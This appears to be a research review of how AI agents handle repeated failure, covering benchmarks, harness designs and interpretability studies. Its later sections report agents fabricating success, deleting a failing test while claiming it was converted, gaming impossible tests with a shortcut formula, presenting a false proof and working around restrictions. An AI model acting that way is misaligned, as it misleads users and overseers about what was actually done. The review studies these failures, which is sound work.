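In reversal-learning tests, a participant repeatedly chooses between two options, and which one is rewarded changes over time. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) changed the rewarded option in a regular pattern. No model recognised the pattern, and the models persisted in their mistakes across 20 blocks of trials. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, including one with a similar task. The two options swapped rewards once, after 50 trials. Centaur shifted only weakly towards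 the better option, and in some runs it kept choosing the old one throughout. Most of these models are old, and none was working as an agent.

ScrambleToolBench tests more recent models on a harder version of the same problem. In one condition, 7 of the 28 tool names move before each new task, and the agent can't know that a name has moved until it calls it. Each task needs four tools, so on average one of them will have moved (4 × 7/28), and even an agent that adapted perfectly would make about one outdated call per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 and Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67. Claude Sonnet 5 still completed all 20 episodes in this condition, so it eventually gave up the old names.

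But it did so inefficiently. The seven names always move in a single cycle, which allows a shortcut. Suppose an agent calls the name it remembers for the file search and gets the network tool. It can then call the network tool's old name, and repeat this with each tool it gets until it reaches the file search. This takes at most six extra calls, compared with about 14 for a random search. Averaged over all tasks, including those that need no moved tool, the shortcut takes 4.25 extra calls per task.

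Claude Sonnet 5 took 32 extra actions per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 24. These totals make the failure look worse than it was, because the shortcut requires a complete map of the tools, and by the end of the first task both agents had successfully used only about 21 or 22 of the 28. A fairer measure is how often an agent tried the next name in the chain within three actions. Gemini did so 11.0% of the time (10.8% by chance) and Claude 14.1% (10.6% by chance). More reasoning led to fewer wasted searches but did not make Claude follow the chain more often.

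### When a familiar method stops working

Singh and colleagues tested whether agents can find another method when one that would normally work fails. They started with command-line tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve and had it identify a condition its successful runs depended on, such as permission to write to a folder. They then removed that condition from the environment but left the instructions and final tests unchanged. They kept a changed task only if the original solution failed and GPT-5.5 solved the new version at least once.

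On the main set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. To find out why, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs. A step counted as a retry if the agent repeated a failed strategy or made only superficial changes that kept the failed assumption. It counted as a revision if the agent got past the obstacle by a different method, and as a diagnosis if the agent identified what had changed.

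| Model | Success on changed tasks | Runs with a retry | Chance that another retry follows | Success after diagnosis and revision | Success after revision alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.5% | 9.8% | 9% | 96% | 68% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 74.7% | 18.1% | 6% | 87% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.2% | 17.4% | 10% | 86% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.9% | 15.2% | 50% | 86% | 59% |
| Grok-4.20 | 35.5% | 40.7% | 45% | 64% | 20% |
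| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.4% | 27.8% | 40% | 64% | 22% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23.6% | 28.1% | 35% | 57% | 16% |

The four weakest models were much more likely to follow one retry with another. Long series of retries must still have been rare. If the chance of another retry is always 50%, a series averages two retries, and if it is always 9%, the average is 1.1.

Retries also can't explain most of the failures. GPT-5.5 failed about 25% of its runs on the changed tasks but retried in only 10%, so at least three fifths of its failures contained no retry. The same holds for GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-Large-3.

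The models differed more in what they did after noticing a problem than in how often they noticed one. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was unexpected in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%.

Every model succeeded more often when it had diagnosed the change before revising its strategy. Diagnosis may not have caused the success, because a change that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to work around. The labelling model also had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to credit successful runs with a diagnosis, although it was instructed not to infer one from the outcome. The test includes only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once, which partly explains GPT-5.5's lead.

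When the instructions described the change without saying how to deal with it, the models regained an average of 72% of their lost success, so they were often able to carry out another method. More reasoning also helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on the changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

Older models had trouble switching to a backup even when an error message stated that their first choice was unavailable. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions. Each question had at least two solutions that used different functions, and the software could disable the first function an agent tried. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open models all became less accurate when this happened, and having to search a large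 library made the backup harder to find. The number of function calls in the backup plan did not affect a problem's difficulty, so the drop was not simply due to longer solutions.

### Agents that train other models

An agent has to decide for itself when to stop refining a weak strategy, because the strategy may only produce disappointing results and not block the plan outright, as a disabled function does. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 runs in which an agent had ten hours to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark. The runs covered seven benchmarks, four small models and three harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode.

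Lim and colleagues described the strategy of each training experiment by its training method, data source and sequence of stages. They counted a difference in any of these from one experiment to the next as a change of strategy, but not bug fixes, data reformatting or learning rate adjustments. Scripts and a language model assigned the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

Agents usually started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, but the version they used differed by agent. Among runs where the starting strategy was identifiable, Claude Code started by updating all of the model's parameters in 71.9%, while Codex CLI started by training a small add-on, which takes fewer resources, in 89.5%. The difference was in the same direction for every combination of benchmark and small model, so the starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task.

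Agents rarely changed strategy from one experiment to the next, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 transitions (2.1%). They changed the training method 35 times, the data source 38 times and the stages once. All the changes of method came from 16 runs, although 900 runs had carried out some training.

The 2.1% is probably somewhat too low. Lim and colleagues could identify the data source on both sides of only 1,401 transitions, and agents changed source in 38 of those (2.7%). If agents changed data sources equally often in the other transitions, the overall rate would be just under 4%. Many transitions also followed a successful experiment, when agents had little reason to switch. The figure shows that changes of strategy were rare, but it doesn't measure how often agents ignored evidence that they needed to change.

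### Experience, extra computation and a prompt to switch

Lim and colleagues ran further tests with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to find out what was limiting the agents. They chose it over newer models because those gave more variable results in this setting or trained on test data. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (short programming problems) and AIME 2025 (competition maths).

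The researchers first gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of practical advice and a second agent that evaluated its results and made suggestions. This raised the average score from 33.3% to 48.6%, but the agent still did not change strategy. In the three runs they examined, it adopted all 22 suggestions for improving its current strategy and none of the 21 for changing strategy.

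On HumanEval, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 evaluations. The main agent wrote reinforcement learning scripts but never ran them, and instead tried 14 variants of supervised fine-tuning. Each repetition counts as a new suggestion, so the 21 rejections are of a few pieces of advice that the main agent repeatedly declined.

The additional computation in these runs also did not lead to a change of strategy. On GSM8K, the agent made about 90% of its gains in the first half of its token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 percentage points. This is weak evidence about the value of reasoning, because Lim and colleagues tracked total tokens and did not vary how much the model reasoned before each decision. Singh and colleagues did vary this, and it made a clear difference for some models.

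Lim and colleagues then tried human guidance. On AIME, before training began, a reviewer asked the agent to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning. The agent did this competently, but then kept adjusting the new strategy even when results got worse. It also repeated attempts that its journal already listed as unsuccessful.

In the last test, the researchers restarted the agent partway through one completed run per benchmark. In one version they asked it to reconsider its strategy, and in another they told it to switch to a specific alternative that included reinforcement learning. In both versions, the agent had only the time left in the original run.

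| After the restart point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Asked to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told which strategy to use | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

Each time the agent was asked to reconsider, it chose to continue with supervised fine-tuning. When it was told which strategy to use, it did better than the original run on GSM8K and HumanEval, while the differences on AIME are too small to mean much. In the AIME run, the small model had solved none of the problems after four hours of training, but the agent still ran four more rounds of supervised fine-tuning, all of which scored zero.

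Lim and colleagues conclude that agents are able to carry out a different strategy but don't decide to reconsider their current one. The claim about ability is well supported, since the agent carried out the alternatives when told to. The claim about deciding is less certain. The researchers chose the restart points and the alternatives after the runs had finished, so their instruction also contained knowledge about what was likely to work. The agent had declined similar advice from the second agent, which suggests that it was not short of ideas. But it may simply treat a user's instructions as binding and another agent's suggestions as optional.

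### Does earlier work keep agents on a dead end?

People sometimes continue with a failing project because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested for a similar effect in agents by inserting unsuccessful work into their histories.

The researchers wrote collections of short documents about invented people and organisations. In one collection, the agent had to find the organisation founded by the curator of an event called the Norwick Trials. Four documents linked the event to the curator and the curator to the right organisation. Other documents linked the event to its organising committee and then to an irrelevant organisation. Before the agent started, its history contained ten searches along this second route. A control history had the same structure and nearly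 the same length, but its ten searches were for unrelated documents.

The agent then had 12 more calls. Xiao and Yu counted it as having switched if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the correct route. With no planted history, every model switched every time.

| Model | Switched after unrelated searches | Switched after dead-end searches |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
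| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 24% |

Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead-end searches, a statistically significant difference for each. MiniMax M2.5 showed no effect. The control rules out history length as the explanation. But only Qwen3-Next usually stayed on the dead end, while the other seven affected models still switched in more than 80% of cases. Xiao and Yu could not run this comparison with Claude Fable 5 because its safety system filters out invented tool histories.

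The effect also seems unlikely to come from agents' attachment to work they have already done. Xiao and Yu told some agents that the earlier work was their own and others that a previous assistant had done it, and this made no detectable difference for any model. For Qwen3-Next, two dead-end steps were enough to cause a large drop in switching. The agents may simply be repeating the kind of search they see in the history. The prompt also asked the agent to continue its investigation "from where you left off", which some models may have taken as an instruction to keep the same approach.

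Agents may behave differently when they do the unsuccessful work themselves. In an exploratory test, Xiao and Yu planted no history, but made the agent's first five searches favour the dead end. In runs that reached a sixth search, the first normal one, most models switched direction at least three quarters of the time, though Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only about half the time. Qwen3-Next switched in 24 of 25 such runs, but stopped before the sixth search in the other 175. The test had no control history, and agents that keep searching may be the ones most willing to change direction.

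### When persistence is the right choice

An agent may be right to keep its strategy. The earlier calculation of when to give up an approach showed that one failure is weak evidence against a method that often fails even when it is sound. Some failures that seem to come from the strategy are caused by small mistakes in carrying it out. In one of Lim and colleagues' additional runs, an agent using GLM-5.2 trained two models that solved only 1 and 2 of the 30 AIME problems. It then found a setting that cut off their answers at 2,048 tokens. Correcting the setting raised both scores to 7 of 30, with no change to the training method.

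Improving an existing strategy can raise scores about as much as changing it. The journal, advice and second agent raised the average score by about 15 percentage points without a change of strategy, while the instructions to switch raised scores by 17 points on GSM8K and 11 on HumanEval. Switching sometimes made results worse, as in one run where a change of method lowered the model's score on an outside measure from 0.539 to 0.478. Of the 35 changes of method, 15 were returns to supervised fine-tuning.

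Switching takes time as well, so it becomes less attractive towards the end of a run. As an illustration, suppose that refining the current strategy gains 2 points an hour, while a new one takes two hours to set up and then gains 4 points an hour. With T hours left, the gains are:

refining: 2T

switching: 4 × (T − 2)

With six hours left, switching strategy gains 16 points and refining the current one gains 12. The gains are equal with four hours left. With three hours left, switching gains 4 points and refining gains 6. An agent that waits until it is certain its strategy has stalled may therefore be right not to switch, even though it should have switched earlier.

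These arguments explain only some of the persistence in the experiments. In Singh and colleagues' tasks, the original solution no longer worked, so repeating it with superficial changes was unlikely to help. In Xiao and Yu's collections, the dead end could not lead to the answer, and another search used one of the 12 calls. Claude Code and Codex CLI also started differently on the same tasks, so it is hard to argue that agents usually persist because they chose the best strategy at the start. The two versions of fine-tuning might be about equally good, but even then the agents had little basis for ruling out methods they had not tried.

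If agents persisted for good reasons, they would switch more often when their results were poor. Claude Code did this to some extent. It never changed strategy in 171 transitions on a tool-use test where its models averaged 86%, but changed strategy in 14 of 132 on AIME, where they averaged 5%. OpenCode changed strategy only once in 196 transitions on AIME, though its models averaged less than 2%. Better results were possible for at least one of the small models in these runs, since the official version of that model, trained by its developer, solved 10 of the 30 problems when it had eight tries at each.

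## What do agents do when they cannot recover?

An agent that can't fix an error or find a way around it can still stop and tell the user what went wrong. Zhao and colleagues labelled all 1,184 failed runs in their Terminal-Bench study to see what agents do in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently checked them against the full record of each run. The runs came from seven models in three harnesses, all on the same 89 tasks.

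### When is a run lost?

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run:

| Point in the run | Website run | Median of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error, which determines the failure | Step 2 | Step 7 |
| Lock-in, after which the agent makes no successful correction | Step 6 | About step 12 |
| First visible sign of the error, if there is one | Step 23 | About step 16 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents typically made the decisive error about a quarter of the way through.

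Agents usually had little time to repair the decisive error. The median gap between that error and lock-in was one step, and 39% of the errors left no steps for repair. But 239 runs, about a fifth, remained recoverable for more than ten steps. The medians in the table are five steps apart, which is possible because the median gap can differ from the gap between medians. For example, three runs with decisive errors at steps 1, 7 and 15 and lock-ins at steps 12, 8 and 16 have medians of 7 and 12, but their gaps are 11, 1 and 1, so the median gap is one step.

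The gap measures how soon agents stopped making useful corrections after an error. Annotators decided when lock-in occurred by looking at what the agent did later, so Zhao and colleagues call these errors only "empirically" unrecoverable. Even where the gap was one step, a better agent might have had much longer to fix the error.

Lost runs are also hard to recognise while they are still going. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs, half of which had failed, and asked whether lock-in had already occurred. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the lost runs when it knew just the name of the task, and 28.8% when it also knew the main requirements. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in. Knowing the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share of these failures it caught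 from 3% to 22%.

### How agents spend the remaining steps

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted all of them by what the agent mainly did from that point on, and counted every remaining step as wasted:

| What the agent mainly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
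| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Wrong repairs and repetition together made up 39% of the runs but 68% of the wasted steps. Agents that made wrong repairs had detected the failure but misdiagnosed its cause. Each repair could look sensible given that diagnosis, but it did not fix the actual problem.

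In one failed run, a wrong diagnosis made the agent's later check useless. The agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It first tried to use *sudo*, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, but got an error because sudo was not installed. It then ran a command that would create the folder directly and, only if that worked, use sudo to create a user group. The same error appeared. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, but the error meant that the folder had been created, since the command would otherwise have stopped before reaching sudo. The agent built the shared folder inside its home directory instead, and its final check confirmed that the permissions there were correct.

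The 28% figure for useless checks partly reflects hindsight. If a check had exposed the error and the agent had then fixed it, the run would not have counted as lost at that point. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents should check less once they suspect trouble. They may need to check different things, such as whether they are in the right folder.

Hindsight also complicates the earlier finding that agents responded in time to a warning sign in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. Some of that gap must exist because agents in successful runs had more opportunity to respond. In a failed run, "in time" means before lock-in, but a successful run has no lock-in, so its agent had the whole run to respond. The median lock-in also came about four steps before the median first sign, so in many failed runs there was probably no visible sign before lock-in.

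Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts went on for a median of 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent spends on a repair. A limit of five steps would be too strict, because about half of the successful recoveries took at least that long. To choose a sensible limit, researchers would need to know how often attempts still succeed after ten or twenty steps.

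### Claiming success after a failure

Agents fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs, presenting false evidence that the task was done. The 15% in the table covers only the runs where this was the main behaviour. In most of the other runs with fabricated success, agents spent more of their remaining steps on something else, such as a wrong repair.

In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median case began exactly at lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failure leads agents to fabricate, rather than the reverse. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an agent that starts inventing results has usually stopped trying to get real ones. No successful correction follows, so the annotators will tend to place lock-in at that step. Some of these agents might have recovered if they had kept working.

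Fabrication differs from a silent miss, where the agent's checks have not shown it that the work is wrong. In one case recorded in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), an agent's output showed that it had found no dose for the drug Xarelto, but the agent still gave a specific number. Other agents in the paper wrote a synthetic report when they could not get the real one, then read and analysed it as if it were a source. A user who saw only the final answer would have no sign that anything had failed.

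When every repair has failed, an agent can still adjust by telling the user about the failure. This takes few steps, and the user can then supply a missing file, fix a broken tool or stop relying on the result. The Terminal-Bench study doesn't show how often agents did this, because the 18% that gave up include both agents that declared failure and agents that simply stopped.

*DecepEval* (2026) found more deception when agents had an incentive to misreport their work than in neutral conditions, in all three kinds of task. In a security task, an agent could not reach a resource it needed because its tool calls failed. The agent correctly noted that it did not know whether a login credential had been revoked, but then reported that the revocation process was complete.

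In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under various kinds of pressure, broken tools and files also led to many of the deceptive reports from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In most models, though, orders that appeared to come from an authority led to more deceptive reports than broken tools and files did. The benchmark has different numbers of tasks for each kind of pressure, so these counts don't show which kind is most likely to produce a deceptive one.

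In ordinary use, serious cases seem to be much rarer than on Terminal-Bench. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but told the user in its summary that it had converted the tests.

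The Terminal-Bench figure is equivalent to about 17% of all runs, including successful ones (0.26 × 1,184 / 1,794). That is still far above 2%, but Zhang counted only severe cases. Two thirds of the Terminal-Bench runs also failed, so agents had many more failures to hide. Because the two studies also used different definitions, the comparison doesn't show that newer agents are more honest.

An agent that reaches a limit may also try to get past it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

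### Representations of desperation

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for processes inside a model that might push it towards cheating after repeated failures. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity while it processed the stories, then subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting pattern of activity, or vector, represents the concept of that emotion. These vectors also become active when the model reads about other people's emotions, so an active "desperate" vector does not by itself mean that the model is in a desperate state.

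They then tracked the "desperate" vector's activity during a programming task that had no honest solution. The model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers, and one test required an unrealistically fast result. The vector's activity started low, rose with each failed test, and was high when the model noticed a shortcut. The numbers in each test list were evenly spaced, so a formula could give their sum without adding them up. The model used the formula, which would give wrong answers for many other lists. The activity fell when the tests passed.

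This shows only that the activity and the cheating occurred together. To test whether one caused the other, Sofroniew and colleagues used a technique called steering, in which they artificially strengthened or weakened the vectors while the model worked on seven impossible tasks of this kind. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts when they weakened "desperate" and about 70% when they strengthened it by the same amount. Cheating fell from about 65% to about 10% as the "calm" vector grew stronger.

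On the summing task, the model cheated in 30% of attempts without steering and in every attempt with modest steering towards "desperate". In one of the honest attempts, it measured that its solution was five times too slow, tried several alternatives and then explained that the test was probably too strict.

The steering results are good evidence that these representations can affect what a model does after failing, but weaker evidence about what happens in ordinary runs. The 5% and 70% come from steering the model in opposite directions, so the difference overstates the effect of adding desperation to its normal state. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the normal 30% is due to the rise in activity after failed tests.

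The model's text did not reliably reflect this activity. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened "desperate", the model could cheat while its reasoning remained composed. When they weakened "calm", it cheated while writing in capital letters, with exclamations such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

Anthropic found similar activity in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and described two long runs in its April 2026 system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. In the first, the model was asked to prove an inequality that could not be proved. "Desperate" activity rose as it repeatedly failed, and fell when it settled on the trivial case where the free variables are zero. It reworked this approach 56 times and confidently presented an incorrect proof.

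In the second run, the tool for running commands returned no output. The model tried 847 times to get an answer, including by writing the output into file names and sending it through network requests. "Frustrated" activity peaked during the first dozen or so failures, while "desperate" activity rose more slowly. The model finally drafted an apology for being unable to answer. "Desperate" activity was high in both runs, but one ended with a false proof and the other with an admission of failure, so the activity alone doesn't determine whether an agent reports honestly. Anthropic chose these runs as examples, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

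Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion, and stress that the term does not imply that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether even this term fits. In people and animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while the evidence from Claude mainly shows changes in output. Claude's representations are also more uniform than the brain activity that neuroscientists find in human emotion.

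### Distress-like language

Some models write as if they were upset when they keep failing. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models from seven families tasks that included unsolvable number puzzles, and rejected every answer. In the longest version, the user told the model seven times, in neutral terms, that its answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each response for negative emotional language, from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete breakdown).

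Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, scored at least 5 in more than 70% of these long conversations, and its average rose from 1.5 in the first response to 5.5 in the eighth. Models from other developers scored 5 or higher less than 1% of the time. Google's Gemini models also wrote self-critical apologies. These were conversations, not agent runs, and the model learned only that it was wrong. An agent usually gets more specific feedback and has more ways to respond.

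The difference between model families seems to come from post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models continued partly written answers with similar levels of frustration. Post-training increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

Soligo and colleagues removed most of the distress-like language by training Gemma to prefer calm responses over frustrated ones, using 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles. The share of responses scoring at least 5 fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, with no loss on maths or reasoning benchmarks. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) warns that such training could teach a model to hide its internal representations without removing them. However, Soligo and colleagues found that internal signs of negative emotion in Gemma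 had also decreased.

Dhoot and Shah repeated the test in *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma* and found that Gemma 4 became much less frustrated than Gemma 3. Gemma 4's replies still grew somewhat more frustrated with each rejection, but its reasoning remained analytical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grew more frustrated in both its replies and its reasoning. These measurements are very uncertain.

Dhoot and Shah also rewrote a model's first six responses to sound more frustrated. Gemma 3 continued in the same tone, while Gemma 4's frustration scores dropped sharply in its next responses. Gemma 3 may have been continuing the style of its context, much as small models copy a failed tool call. If so, an agent's distressed messages could lead it to keep writing that way even after the original problem is gone.

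## Do better error messages, resets or outside help improve recovery?

The harness controls what an agent reads after an error, so developers can change how the agent responds without retraining the model. They can reword or move the error message, delete the failed attempt, restore earlier files, or have another program intervene.

### The same error in a different place

Woo and colleagues tested whether a model's next action depends on where an error message appears. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and fixed the study plan before collecting data. The models always chose the most likely next token, so any difference in behaviour came from changes to the conversation.

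In the first experiment, a model called a tool, for example to look up a flight, and the call failed. The standard harness left the error in the tool's result. In other versions, the researchers added a sentence of guidance there, such as that retrying the same call should succeed, or they deleted the failed call and described the failure in a note attached to the user's request. The table shows how often each model correctly repeated the call after a temporary fault:

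| Model | Standard | Guidance in tool result | Note without guidance | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 78% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

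All the models except Llama retried too rarely with the standard harness. Adding a sentence to the tool result was enough to fix this in two of them, but it had little effect on others until it appeared in the user's turn.

The note without guidance made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to call the tool again, whether or not that made sense. After errors that the model could not fix, it correctly stopped in only 30% of cases, compared with 100% with the standard harness. Adding the guidance brought the figure back to 100%. Because the guidance states the right action, these results show how well models follow advice but give little evidence of how well they diagnose errors themselves.

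Llama-3.1-8B never stopped after an unfixable error when the harness had deleted the failed call, even when the researchers added the sentence "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed it. Adding a new message without keeping the failed call did not make the model stop.

In the second experiment, Woo and colleagues therefore compared deleting the failed call with keeping it and putting the same note in a new user message. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unfixable errors with the standard harness, 2% when the harness deleted the call, and 100% when it kept the call and added the message. Keeping the call raised the share of correct next actions by 3.9 percentage points in the smaller group of models and 5.3 in the larger group, but almost all of this gain came from the Llama models.

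The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. Keeping the call and adding the note raised the share of correct actions by about 34 percentage points over the standard harness for both models tested. This also worked better than deleting the call for Qwen3.6-27B (57.8% compared with 45.6%), but for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the difference could easily be due to chance.

### From one action to a whole task

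Woo and colleagues then took the version that keeps the call and built it into the software that runs the models. The software had to recognise and classify the errors by itself. On ToolMaze, it raised success after visible faults by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

The software gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. A comparison system that was given the type of every fault scored another 16.8 points higher with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones, so classifying errors more accurately might help further. Some of these gains are not completed tasks, because ToolMaze counts stopping as success when a fault is permanent.

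Scores did not measurably improve on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks graded by comparing the final state of the environment with the correct one. They changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. The system that had full information about every fault did no better, so misclassified errors are unlikely to be the main reason. Correcting one step may not be enough to change the outcome of a long task.

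A small test with a coding agent suggests that guidance can also make agents more honest about failure. In 12 runs, the agent needed data from a service that refused access. With the standard harness, it wrote a results file in 5 runs despite having no real data. With the guidance, it never wrote such a file and reported the problem in all 12 runs.

How much a more detailed error message helps seems to depend on what the original message leaves out. Woo and colleagues cite two studies with different results. Ray and Goyal found that listing the permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. Prokopiou and colleagues found that agents writing database queries did about as well with the database's own error messages as with more detailed feedback.

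### Should the harness keep a failed attempt?

Developers disagree about whether failed attempts should stay in the context. Woo and colleagues cite a 2025 post about building the agent Manus, in which Ji argued for keeping failed attempts so that the model has evidence of the failure and stops repeating the action. Yang recommends always clearing the context before a retry.

Yang's recommendation is based on the formula described earlier, which probably overstates the harm from a failed attempt because it doesn't account for some tasks being harder than others. Deleting a failed attempt can also lead the agent to repeat it, as happened in the clean retries in *Feedback That Backfires*.

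A reset can also fail when the harness deletes the conversation but keeps the agent's changes. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested this on four hard bug-fixing tasks where runs by GPT-5.6 Luna often ended after three invalid tool calls in a row. Instead of ending the run, the new harness deleted the conversation, kept the edited files, and gave the agent the original task with a short summary of the changes. The agent solved the task in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 without the reset, and the average cost rose by 57%. A fresh conversation was clearly not enough to rescue most runs, though the tasks were too hard to rule out a modest benefit.

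A fresh start worked better when the agent could choose whether to reuse its old edits. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a small model monitored coding runs and stopped those it predicted would fail. Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of tasks without this system and 66.8% when stopped runs restarted from scratch. It solved 71.8% when they restarted with a clean copy of the project and the option to inspect and apply the old edits. The stopped runs evidently contained useful work that was lost when restarting from scratch.

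The researchers passed on code instead of a written summary because they had found long summaries led the new attempt back to the old reasoning. A description of a failure can rule out an approach without repeating the failed action word for word, but it can also pass on a wrong diagnosis. In the earlier example of the shared folder, the agent believed it lacked permission to create /srv/shared. Recording that belief in a note would have misled the next attempt, while quoting the error about the missing program would have been accurate.

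Keeping a failed attempt in the agent's context therefore makes the most sense when the attempt's effects remain in the environment or when the agent needs evidence of the failure to know that it should stop. Deleting it makes more sense when the attempt contains a long line of mistaken reasoning and the harness can also undo its effects.

### AgentRewind

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a harness that saves a checkpoint of the conversation and files before each model response. The agent has two extra tools, one to list earlier checkpoints and one to return to a checkpoint. When it goes back, it writes a note about what it has learned, such as which assumption was wrong. The harness restores both the conversation and the files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

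In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. The agent finished the repairs but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. An agent that could only continue from that point created new damaged files whose contents did not match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs and completed the task.

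Going back also discards any good work done since the checkpoint. In the website example, returning to step 2 would have removed every page GPT-5 had written, so moving the pages to the right folder would probably have been quicker. Rewinding is most useful when damage is hard to reverse in other ways.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 hidden requirements each. When an agent submits its work, it learns only about the first requirement it has not met. It fails the task if five submissions in a row stop at the same requirement.

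| What happens after a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent continues from its current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Agent restarts with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Agent can return to a checkpoint (AgentRewind) | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference between AgentRewind and restarting could be due to chance. A further test gives a cleaner comparison between rewinding and continuing. The researchers continued each of 50 failed runs from the same state, with and without the ability to rewind. Agents completed 30% of the tasks when they could rewind and 8% when they could not.

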